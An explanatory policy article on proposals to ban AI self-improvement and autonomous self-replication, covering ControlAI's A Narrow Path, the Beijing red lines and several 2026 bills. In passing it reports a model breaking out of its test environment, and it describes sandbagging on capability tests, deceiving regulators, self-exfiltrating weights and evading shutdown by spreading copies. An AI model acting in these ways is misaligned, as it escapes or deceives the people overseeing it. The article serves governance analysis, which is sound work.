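# Bans on specific dangerous AI functions: self-improvement and autonomous replication

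## What it means to ban a function rather than general intelligence

A function ban forbids a specific thing an AI system does or can do, however capable the system is otherwise. Proposals to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will, mostly target two functions: AI systems improving AI systems, and AI systems copying themselves to other computers without permission. ControlAI, a campaign group, included a ban on AI improving AI in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*, and members of the United States Congress took up the idea in 2026.

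Two American bills of September 2026 show the choice between banning general intelligence and banning a function. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw "artificial superintelligence", which it defines chiefly by general capability, meaning how well a system performs across many different tasks. Five days after they unveiled it, news came that Representative Ro Khanna was planning the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), relying on CNBC's account of a summary, reports that Khanna's bill would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one.

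Both bills contain other provisions, but these two clauses cover different systems. Khanna's clause, on its own, would let a company build a system that outperformed every chemist and lawyer, as long as the system did not improve itself. A mediocre system that constantly rewrote its own code would fall outside the Sanders–Casar definition.

A function ban is attractive because it would prohibit only one or two dangerous activities and leave most existing uses of general-purpose models, such as medicine, programming and office work, untouched. But someone has to define exactly what is forbidden, which is hard.

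### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights and feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other material. The network predicts the next fragment, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of such predictions, the network is good at predicting and also at answering questions, writing code and much else. Further rounds reward it for following instructions and solving problems correctly. This whole process is called training, and the software that runs it is the training program, which loads the data, divides the work among chips, measures errors and updates weights.

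The training program is ordinary code that a person can read line by line, but nobody can read the weights that way. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to run capability evaluations, which test whether it can do a given thing when pushed to try.

A model's finished weights are a set of files, and whoever copies them has the model, so AI systems copying themselves is a practical worry. European guidance on incident reporting already lists "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" among serious cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the phrase refers roughly to someone, or the model itself, copying the weights out of a secure environment.

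A copy does nothing until it runs on suitable chips, though. A developer needs computing power, meaning chips and time to run them, both to train a model and to run each copy. A model that escaped with its own weights would still have to find, rent or steal machines.

On its own, a model only produces output such as text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model uses each result to write the next command until the job is finished. A coding agent edits and tests a company's programs this way. At an AI company, those programs include the one that trains its models, so a coding agent can edit that too.

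The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes AI systems as increasingly automating parts of their own development at frontier companies, which build the most capable models. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

### Four things a rule can name

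A legislature that wants to head off a takeover by forbidding something could write any of these sentences:

- "No person may develop an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks."
- "No person may train a model with more than $100 million of computing power."
- "No person may do research on methods that cut the computing power a given model requires."
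- "No AI system may copy itself to another computer without authorisation."

The sentence about human performance describes a level of general ability and closely follows the Sanders–Casar bill. The sponsors' summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", while *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describe a ban on systems that exceed human cognition. A system that only equalled people would be illegal under the first wording but legal under the second. The phrase "a broad range" is just as open to dispute, and an exact number of tasks would encourage developers to stop one task below it.

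Computing power is far easier to measure, because chips, electricity and invoices leave traces and no one has to test the model. The $100 million figure comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, which uses it to decide which models to cover (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill would require companies to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it would not ban any of the models it covers. A spending threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve, because the same money buys a more capable model.

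That weakness is one reason to want the sentence about research, since a drafter may try to stop people from looking for better methods if those methods can weaken a limit on computing power. A research ban applies the earliest of the four, before any dangerous system exists, and it restricts what people study and publish. It is also the least targeted, because work on efficient training helps a hospital that wants a small, cheap model as much as it helps anyone building a dangerous one.

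The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, names a specific function to prohibit: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The article separates unacceptable uses of AI, which are things people do with it, from unacceptable behaviours, which are things a system must not do even when a user's legitimate request would call for them. Rules on use normally work through penalties afterwards, while rules on behaviour can also impose design requirements beforehand, much as aviation rules do.

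Self-replication fits the behaviour category better than automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better ones. That category suits automated research badly because a company usually starts the work and wants the result, so a ban would restrict the company at least as much as the AI system.

The two functions also differ in how sharply a drafter can define them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-replication with "power-seeking". It is hard to say when an AI has sought power, since a system that asks for faster access to information may only be doing its job well. Self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, so a clear technical definition looks more feasible. This argument is persuasive for copying, because a second set of weights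 either exists on another machine or does not. But the article describes self-replication as a system "copying or improving itself", and improvement comes in degrees. Fixing a typo in the training program and introducing a new learning method both make the next model better, but by very different amounts.

### Act, capability and purpose

After choosing a function to ban, a drafter still has to decide which fact, called the trigger, puts a developer in breach. The trigger can be an act (the system performed the function), a capability (it could) or a purpose (someone meant it to).

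Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that the program for training its next model leaves expensive chips idle while they wait for data. She tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent rewrites the data-loading code, tests it and reports that training now runs eight per cent faster. She skims the change and accepts it, and the company uses the new program to train the model.

Suppose the law has an act trigger: no AI system may alter a program that trains AI systems. The company is in breach as soon as the agent saves its change, even if the change was small and the engineer was only trying to save money. Many drafts soften this with a human approval condition, which allows a function if a person explicitly approves and assists. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* (Zeng, Guan and colleagues) summarises the red line that scientists issued in Beijing in 2024 as covering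 replication or improvement "without human approval and assistance". Under that wording, the company might not be in breach if the engineer's quick look counts as approval.

Now suppose the ban depends on capability, so that no one may operate a system able to carry out AI research unaided. The data-loading fix is very little evidence either way, because compliance depends on how the agent does in evaluations that set it whole research projects. If it fails them, the company is within the law however many files the agent rewrites. If it passes, the company was already in breach before the engineer typed her request.

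A law with a purpose trigger might forbid building or running an AI system in order to create self-improving AI. By the engineer's account, she made the edit to stop wasting chip time, so she did not breach the law. But an investigator could conclude that the same edit was a breach after finding a company plan that lists it as a step toward handing all research over to agents.

Changing the facts changes which rule bites:

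| Situation | Act trigger | Capability trigger | Purpose trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent speeds up data loading; it fails tests of unaided research; the engineer wants to save chip time | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| A team tries to make a model build its own successor; the model is too weak and changes nothing | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| A company uses an agent only to answer customers; tests show it could do AI research unaided | No breach | Breach | No breach |

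Real proposals use all three, sometimes without making clear which one applies. The Forum's line on copying describes an act. The Sanders–Casar bill relies mainly on capability. It covers any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden level of ability, and it also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Khanna's phrase, models that recursively self-improve, could cover models that have done so or models that are able to, which are very different sets.

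A ban triggered by an act gives companies the most certainty but may come too late, because harm may already be under way by the time an unauthorised copy exists. A ban triggered by a capability applies earlier, but it also forbids systems that would never have caused harm, and it works only as well as the tests for that capability. A ban triggered by purpose relies on a concept familiar from criminal law, but it misses accidents, such as a system that begins improving itself without anyone intending it, which is close to the case people fear most.

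Banning self-improvement poses an additional difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to build up through many compounding gains in models and tools rather than a single breakthrough, and finds no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause. One response is to measure self-improvement before banning it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would have federal evaluators test how far a model can do AI research by itself and let them ask companies for figures on work that no human reviewed.

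### Why these two functions, and where the idea began

People who fear a sudden takeover single out self-improvement and replication because the first could leave humans too little time to keep control and the second could stop them from shutting a system down. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the standard account of self-improvement, in which an AI that could improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with nearly any goal. On that account, the improved version could then improve itself again, and so on until the systems were too capable for anyone to control. Capability might jump faster than people could test it or respond. Replication matters because shutting a model down means stopping the machines that run it, which works only while people know where every copy is. The World Economic Forum article gives evasion of shutdown as a particular reason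 for its ban on copying. Some of the people building these systems share the worry about self-improvement. Meta's chief AI officer, quoted in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if self-improvement is fully unconstrained.

The argument about self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile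 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In Good's account of the intelligence explosion, a machine first surpasses people at everything, so it is also better at designing machines. A ban on general intelligence above the human level would therefore have been enough to prevent the explosion. The case for a separate ban on self-improvement depends on the claim that an AI might become good enough at AI research to start improving itself while still lagging behind people at other tasks.

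The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers both self-improvement and self-replication. Its 23 principles grew out of a conference held that year by the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Principle 22 applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, so whether it applies depends on what a system is designed to do. It requires only "strict safety and control measures", so a developer who took enough care could build such a system and still comply. The list drew wide support. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution that repeats the list, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories.

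The institute's later campaigns targeted general capability. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its statement of September 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In September 2026 the institute returned to a specific function, recursive self-improvement, with more urgency than in 2017. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), by the institute's director of policy, was a response to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models.

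## A Narrow Path: its four conditions and its rule against AI improving AI

*A Narrow Path* is ControlAI's plan to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and director, describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building such systems. Phase 1 (Stability) would add international institutions so that competition between countries or a rogue developer could not undermine those laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists would learn to measure and predict intelligence, and developers would use that science to build powerful AI that people control.

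Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from autumn 2024. He argued that a fixed number makes planners check whether their measures would hold for that long, instead of settling for measures that help a little. He also expects governments to need much of that time to build institutions and a new science. The plan puts superintelligence 3 to 15 years away, so a five-year ban could run out before the danger arrives.

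Miotti regards computing power as the best stand-in for intelligence, which nobody can yet measure directly, but he does not trust a cap on computing power alone to enforce the halt. Developers once got much better models from the same computing power by following the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better recipe for dividing that power between the size of a model and the amount of training data. And OpenAI's o1, new at the time of the interview, gave better answers because it used more computing power after training, while working on a question, which a cap on training does not count.

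Phase 0 has four conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs able to break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. Only the first two are function bans. The third requires proof that an AI is bounded, and the fourth limits general capability. ControlAI therefore wants function bans alongside a general limit.

### No AIs improving AIs

ControlAI later put the conditions into short, legal-sounding sentences for lawmakers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for governments in general, states the rule as "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", adding "particularly those not directly written by humans". *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which ControlAI submitted to a White House office collecting ideas for a national AI plan, repeats the sentence and gives its purpose as "to prevent runaway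 AI development that humans cannot control".

Under A Narrow Path's rule, a company is in breach once one of its AI systems has improved another, whatever anyone intended. Unlike the Beijing scientists' red line, the rule makes no exception for human approval, so an engineer is not protected by reading and accepting every change her coding agent makes.

Miotti calls the condition necessary because AI that improves AI can undo any other limit. For example, if a regulator caps training at a level where models are safe today, and AI systems then find methods that get twice as much out of the same chips, models trained under the cap may no longer be safe. He also shares the worry that improvement at machine speed would outpace people.

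Miotti's clearest example of what the ban would forbid is GPT-4 giving considerable help in developing GPT-5. He considers an AI tool that transcribes a meeting of AI developers harmless. He also leaves the use of AI to design chips out of the ban, which is a real gap if the worry is speed, since better chips also make better models. His answers about the cases in between are vaguer. When the interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve the company's systems, Miotti did not say whether the ban would cover this. He said that the danger grows with the share of work that people hand to a machine they do not understand, that companies should have protocols and teach their staff to avoid full recursive self-improvement, and that courts would settle the edge cases. He also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already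 using their models to speed up the engineers who build the next ones.

### No breakout, and where copying fits

Breakout means that a system escapes the computing environment its developer confined it to. Miotti compares safeguards around such a system to a jail cell that the prisoner can open. OpenAI's September 2024 report on o1 contains a small example. Testers gave the model a hacking puzzle that turned out to be broken, and the model gained control of the virtual machine hosting it. The model then started a new environment and solved the puzzle there, having crossed one boundary without leaving the server.

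ControlAI has not settled on what would breach this rule. Under the brief, systems "must not be able to escape", so the ability itself is a breach, and a regulator would test for it with capability evaluations. Under the filing, they "must not escape", so a regulator would have to wait for an incident. But a note in brackets adds that models must not "become capable of evading security measures", and a court would have trouble reconciling the two. Miotti's account in the Future of Life Institute interview is closer to the brief: the company must show that it is not building such models on purpose, it must remove or constrain the ability if it finds one, and if it cannot do that, the model should not exist.

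Both texts also forbid a system from accessing outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the degree or scope of access unsafe. Ordinary agent work, such as booking a flight for a user, requires such access, so how much of it would be allowed depends almost entirely on the regulator.

ControlAI says its regulator should prohibit "unauthorised replication", yet none of the four prohibitions mentions copying. The breakout rule covers the most frightening case, in which a model copies its weights to a rented server, because the model would have reached an outside machine. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that starts extra copies of itself on its developer's computers, inside its intended environment.

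### No unbounded AIs

An unbounded AI is a system whose developer cannot say in advance what it will be able to do. Miotti contrasts AI developers with engineers, who calculate how many cars a bridge will bear before it is built. AI developers find out what a model can do after training it, and are sometimes still finding out a year later.

Some AI systems meet this condition easily. A network that has learned only from cancer scans and can only output text will not be able to hack anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is superhuman at its job and useless outside it. Miotti does not think that generality by itself makes a system unbounded. A developer could, for instance, bound a general model for chemical weapons by showing that it had never seen any chemistry and had not worked it out from other material. But he concedes that nobody has yet bounded a general system.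 By that account, no general-purpose model of 2024 met the condition, at least for the abilities that would worry a regulator, and it might turn out to be the strictest of the four.

ControlAI's brief for lawmakers is easier to satisfy. It bans developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which it defines as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". This requires less than showing that the AI lacks those capabilities. A company could admit that its model can take over a network but argue that its training makes it refuse.

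The safety case also determines who bears the burden of proof under the other conditions. The rule against AI improving AI does not require a developer to prove anything beforehand, so the burden falls on the inspector. But if the regulator named AI research as a capability of concern, the developer would have to show, before running a model, that it would not do AI research.

### The limit on general intelligence

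The brief states the fourth condition as a flat rule that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". ControlAI would enforce it mainly by licensing. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and their application would have to include a plan for shutting the model down if it posed unacceptable risks. Data centres and cloud companies would need a licence if their machines could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. A data centre running continuously at that speed would take a little over three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the rule also covers facilities too slow to train a model that needs a licence in a reasonable time. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, which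 they would get automatically if they had not made the model significantly more capable.

The prohibitions also apply below these thresholds. A company could train a model without a license, using a tenth of the compute that requires one, and still break the law by letting that model improve another.

The plan's limit on general capability and its ban on AI improving AI depend on each other. ControlAI measures general capability by computing power and scores on tests of general intelligence. More efficient methods make computing power a weaker measure, and the ban is meant to slow the search for them. The limit is still needed because, as Salib argues, self-improvement is not a necessary condition for catastrophe, and humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without AI's help. Anyone who proposed function bans instead of a general limit would have to answer this objection, but ControlAI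 does not because it proposes both.

Under the brief, a regulator could penalise a developer by taking away its licences, deleting its AI systems and pursuing it under criminal law. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an analysis of how the plan might fare in China, reports that the plan itself would let regulators stop training runs or whole projects, permanently revoke licences, have teams fired, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

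### What a "found system" is

Read literally, a ban on AI improving AI would cover a lot of ordinary software, because people use "AI" for everything from chess programs with hand-written rules to ChatGPT. ControlAI coined the term "found system" to narrow the ban.

The test depends first on how a program was made. A program is ordinary software if people wrote its instructions, however clever it is. Other programs come from a mathematical procedure that searches through possible settings and keeps the ones that score well, as a training program does with a neural network's weights. Miotti singles out these systems because their makers cannot tell in advance what limits they have.

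As he describes the rule, a regulator would apply the test to both the system doing the improving and the system being improved. Only one of the four combinations of results would be illegal.

| What does the improving | What it improves | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found system | Found system | GPT-4 gives considerable help in developing GPT-5 | Forbidden |
| Found system | Hand-written software | A chatbot tidies up a payroll program | Allowed |
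| Hand-written software | Found system | An ordinary training program adjusts a model's weights | Allowed |
| Hand-written software | Hand-written software | One program strips wasted steps out of another | Allowed |

The third row matters more than it seems to, because every training program improves a found system. A rule based only on what is being improved would therefore ban all training. A Narrow Path avoids this by applying its rule only when the improver is also a found system.

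But the table is hard to apply to AI research. A model that helps build its successor almost never edits the successor's weights. It edits the training program or the code that prepares the data, most of which people wrote by hand. Read literally, the rule would put a chatbot that speeds up a training program in the second row, with the payroll program, and would miss nearly everything people mean by automated AI research. Miotti's example of GPT-4 and GPT-5 only makes sense if indirect help counts. His only guide to how indirect the help may be is the word "considerably", which leaves it unclear whether the rule covers an everyday bug fix in a training program.

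The brief for lawmakers blurs the definition further. It replaces the term "found system" with a phrase about systems "not directly written by humans", introduced by the word "particularly". Hand-written systems are therefore still covered, though with less emphasis. The phrase also describes the systems being improved and places no condition on the improver. A legislature that copied the sentence would pass a broader law than the one Miotti described.

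### The argument over the definition

When ControlAI announced the plan online in 2024, a critic suggested dropping the self-improvement condition and keeping the other three. The critic thought the condition added little protection beyond the rest of the plan, and that it would be either too unpopular for governments to adopt or, if watered down, too weak to be useful.

ControlAI asked whether the critic still found the condition too onerous, given that the found-system definition limited the rule to a very small subset of AI activity and left most innocuous software alone. Another commenter asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since training finds their weights by an optimisation method. If so, the commenter thought, the rule was still fairly onerous.

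The commenter is clearly right about the definition, since Miotti himself uses ChatGPT as an example of a found system. But the rule only forbids using found systems to improve found systems, so it does not burden everyone who uses one. A lawyer could still draft contracts with ChatGPT, for example. ControlAI was counting activities while the commenter was counting systems, and both counts are correct.

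ControlAI's count is the less useful one for judging the rule's burden, though. The forbidden activity may be a tiny share of everything people do with software, but it is a large and growing share of what frontier developers do, and the rule is aimed at them. The definition barely reduces their burden, because the AI tools an AI researcher would want are all found systems. It mostly exempts hand-written software that few people would have expected the ban to cover.

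I think the critic is half right that the condition covers few extra dangers. If the limit on general intelligence worked perfectly, a model that AI systems had improved past the human level would already be illegal, and the self-improvement rule would add nothing. But the limit relies on computing power and test scores, and Miotti's central argument is that computing power is an imperfect proxy. Another reader of the 2024 announcement thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. The self-improvement rule is therefore more useful if the general limit is weak. Lermen also argues, in a June 2026 preprint, that automated AI research poses new risks that differ from those of research by people. If that is right, the critic was wrong to treat the condition as nearly redundant.

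The critic's second objection has held up better, but only in part. The claim that the rule is too unpopular looks doubtful where politicians are concerned. Khanna's planned bill would restrict the same function, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* (2025) reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, backed its campaign in under three months. They endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, though, not this particular rule. But the definition did not resolve the dilemma between a rule that is too costly and one that is too weak. If indirect help counts, the rule forbids work that the leading companies were already doing every day in 2024. If it does not, they can have the model edit code and let the code do the improving. Miotti's answer about the OpenAI researcher leaves that choice to the courts, and so acknowledges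 that it is still open.

### The Apart Research exercise

In June 2025 ControlAI hosted a "policy sprint" with Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety. Participants looked for ways the Phase 0 policies could fail.

Gideon Daniel Giftson reviewed all six policies. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, which reproduces the abstract, Giftson found vague definitions that needed correcting, judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound, and thought states had too little reason to sign the treaty. Giftson also criticised the licensing system as unfair and the whole plan for not preparing for rare, unforeseen disasters. The proposed changes would go further than ControlAI's plan, with oversight starting at chip factories and a moratorium on all development of general AI systems until the tools for analysing them caught up.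 Even then, Giftson did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

The reviewer of that entry listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, among its useful points. Sandbagging weakens the parts of the plan that depend on capability. If the law forbids models that are able to escape, and inspectors test for this by asking a model to try, a model that fails on purpose would pass as legal. The rule against AI improving AI is less vulnerable because it is triggered by something that has already happened, which may have left traces in a company's code.

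*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, from the same sprint, barely covers the technical side. It examines what would happen to the treaty in China and identifies four assumptions that might not hold there.

The plan calls for national regulators to be independent of politics. In a one-party state, according to the analysis, they will not be. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, under pressure from central authorities alarmed by Jack Ma's public criticism. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth, could also protect a prized AI company from regulation. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

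The third assumption is that companies will police themselves. In one invented scenario, a Chinese lab trains several partial models on local and grey-market chips, each under the licensing threshold. The lab's oversight committee approves everything, and after the audit the lab merges the parts into a much more capable system. The last assumption is that China's leaders would keep wanting the treaty. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it loses less by leaving, and according to the analysis, this would be the biggest obstacle.

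The analysis offers scenarios and analogies without estimating how likely any of them is, and it allows that the United States and its leading labs may currently be a bigger obstacle than China. It does not call the treaty hopeless, and it proposes copying an arrangement in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors already work alongside bodies under Party-led ministries. It would add early rewards for joining, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from safe AI. The point about captured regulators is probably the most serious problem for a function ban. A giant data centre is hard to hide from foreigners, but only the company and any inspector it lets in would know whether a model had rewritten some training code.

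### National ban or international agreement

*A Narrow Path* asked countries to adopt the Phase 0 measures immediately. The Direct Institutional Plan also starts with individual nations, whose domestic action is meant to build pressure for a treaty. In this campaign, supporters draft policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then press them on everyone involved in making law, from legislators to journalists. ControlAI names "automated AI research and hacking" as examples of the precursors to prohibit and lists the prohibition among policies that a country can adopt at once. The filing in Washington also put domestic action first, with an American regulator enforcing the four prohibitions, followed by deals with Britain, France and China.

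In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay ControlAI published in 2026, Leahy and Alfour take a different line and oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States. To explain why, they distinguish superintelligence, meaning systems powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", from its precursors, meaning all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it. They think any country does well to ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as anyone else. But precursors are also useful for war, science and business, so a country that gives one up alone hands its rivals an advantage. Leahy and Alfour therefore think restrictions on precursors should come through international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries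 has joined, with mutual inspection and escalating penalties such as export controls and trade embargoes.

This is a change of position on precursors in general. In 2025 ControlAI wanted nations to prohibit some precursors first and negotiate later, but in 2026 Leahy and Alfour wrote that banning *any* of them unilaterally would hurt America. Their definition of precursors is broad enough to include automated AI research, which ControlAI had called a precursor the year before.

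The evidence is thinner on automated AI research. The essay is about data centres, limits its discussion of precursors to computing power and the AI systems now in circulation, and neither withdraws nor mentions the earlier demand. Leahy and Alfour might argue that a model improving its successor belongs with superintelligence among the things too dangerous for any country to allow, but they do not say so. As the texts stand, someone lobbying for a national ban on AI improving AI could cite ControlAI in 2025, and an opponent could respond by quoting ControlAI in 2026.

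The essay's best argument against a data-centre ban is that companies would put the money into better algorithms instead. The original GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train, and an equivalent now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less, with no new building required. The same argument is also the best one for a rule against AI improving AI, because such a rule would restrict the search for better algorithms and a data-centre ban would not. But under the essay's principle for precursors, the rule would have to wait until enough other countries had agreed to it.

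## Other proposals: scientists' red lines, bills and company thresholds

Scientists drafted an international rule against self-improving AI several months before ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West agreed on five red lines in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. Campaigners, legislators and AI companies have since written rules about the same functions, but the wording varies so much that the same conduct by a company could comply with one rule and break another.

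### The Beijing red line

The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves and assists. The other four lines cover seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks and deceiving designers or regulators.

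The words "be able to" make the trigger a capability, so a company would cross the line as soon as its model could copy itself without help, even if the model never had. Human approval of a particular change would not settle whether the line had been crossed. The engineer who accepted her coding agent's faster data-loading code did approve it, but the question is whether the agent could have made the change without her. It probably could have, since she only skimmed the result. A lenient regulator might still treat the line as a ban on acting without permission, which is how the World Economic Forum's version works.

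The scientists asked for human assistance as well as approval. A manager who clicks "yes" and lets an agent run for a month has approved the work but hardly assisted with it. Their red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". A large model could therefore help to train a smaller, weaker one, as companies often do to get a cheap version of an expensive product, but it could not build its own successor without human approval and assistance.

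The red line has no expiry date, and the scientists described their list as incomplete. They proposed no fines or prison terms. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and a country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. ControlAI's safety case also puts the burden of proof on developers.

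The line on deception supports the others by forbidding any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross them. A model that deliberately failed a test of self-copying would breach this line. Inspectors would still have to detect the deception, and the better a model is at deceiving them, the less likely they are to succeed.

### The Global Call and its deadline

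The IDAIS statement is not binding. In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a campaign for governments to agree on binding red lines. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) set a deadline of the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

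The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of its examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. The campaign credits this example to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but its wording is looser than the one agreed in Beijing. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements such as routine bug fixes, but its meaning is open to legal dispute. The example also requires only authorisation, so a person could approve a self-improvement loop and then leave it unsupervised.

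The newer wording is easier to enforce in one respect, because the campaign's example forbids developers from building or deploying a machine with the prohibited abilities, and courts can punish developers. The Beijing line describes only what a machine should be unable to do. The campaign proposes a treaty that national governments would write into domestic law, with severe penalties and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance.

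The campaign chose 2026 partly because of expert forecasts it cites, whose median estimate was that AI systems would be able to replicate and spread across the internet by themselves in 2027, possibly as early as late 2025. Under its suggested timetable, governments would endorse first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

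### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments met often in 2026 but agreed on much less than the campaign wanted. Within about six weeks, according to Brookings (2026), G7 leaders met with the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France, and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign's own workshops drew diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six risks came up at each workshop, including loss of control, which covers self-replication, but this shared concern is far from an agreement on what to forbid.

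*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by national leaders issued in September, calls for mandatory testing of frontier models and raises the possibility of an international oversight body. It was partly a response to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

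Brakel, replying for the Future of Life Institute a week later, welcomed the call for an international institution as an excellent first step. Echoing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. Unlike mandatory testing, such a limit would restrict companies before anyone has found a dangerous result. Brakel also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both the United States and China, and warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability.

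*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies made further pledges in Paris on 9 November. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Testing could eventually show a regulator whether a model can copy itself or do AI research unaided, so the pledge is useful groundwork for banning these functions. But none of these steps forbids either function, and the campaign's deadline was by then less than two months away.

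### Two bills in Congress and one in Britain

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would come closest to putting the red line into national law. Stan reports that it would cover models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that, without human involvement, rewrite their basic goals or alter the systems meant to contain them and switch them off. A developer could go ahead only after the government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved the work. Khanna would require approval from the government, whereas the Beijing scientists would have accepted it from a person working with the system. His rule therefore resembles a licence requirement more than a permanent ban, though nobody could get a licence until the rules were written.

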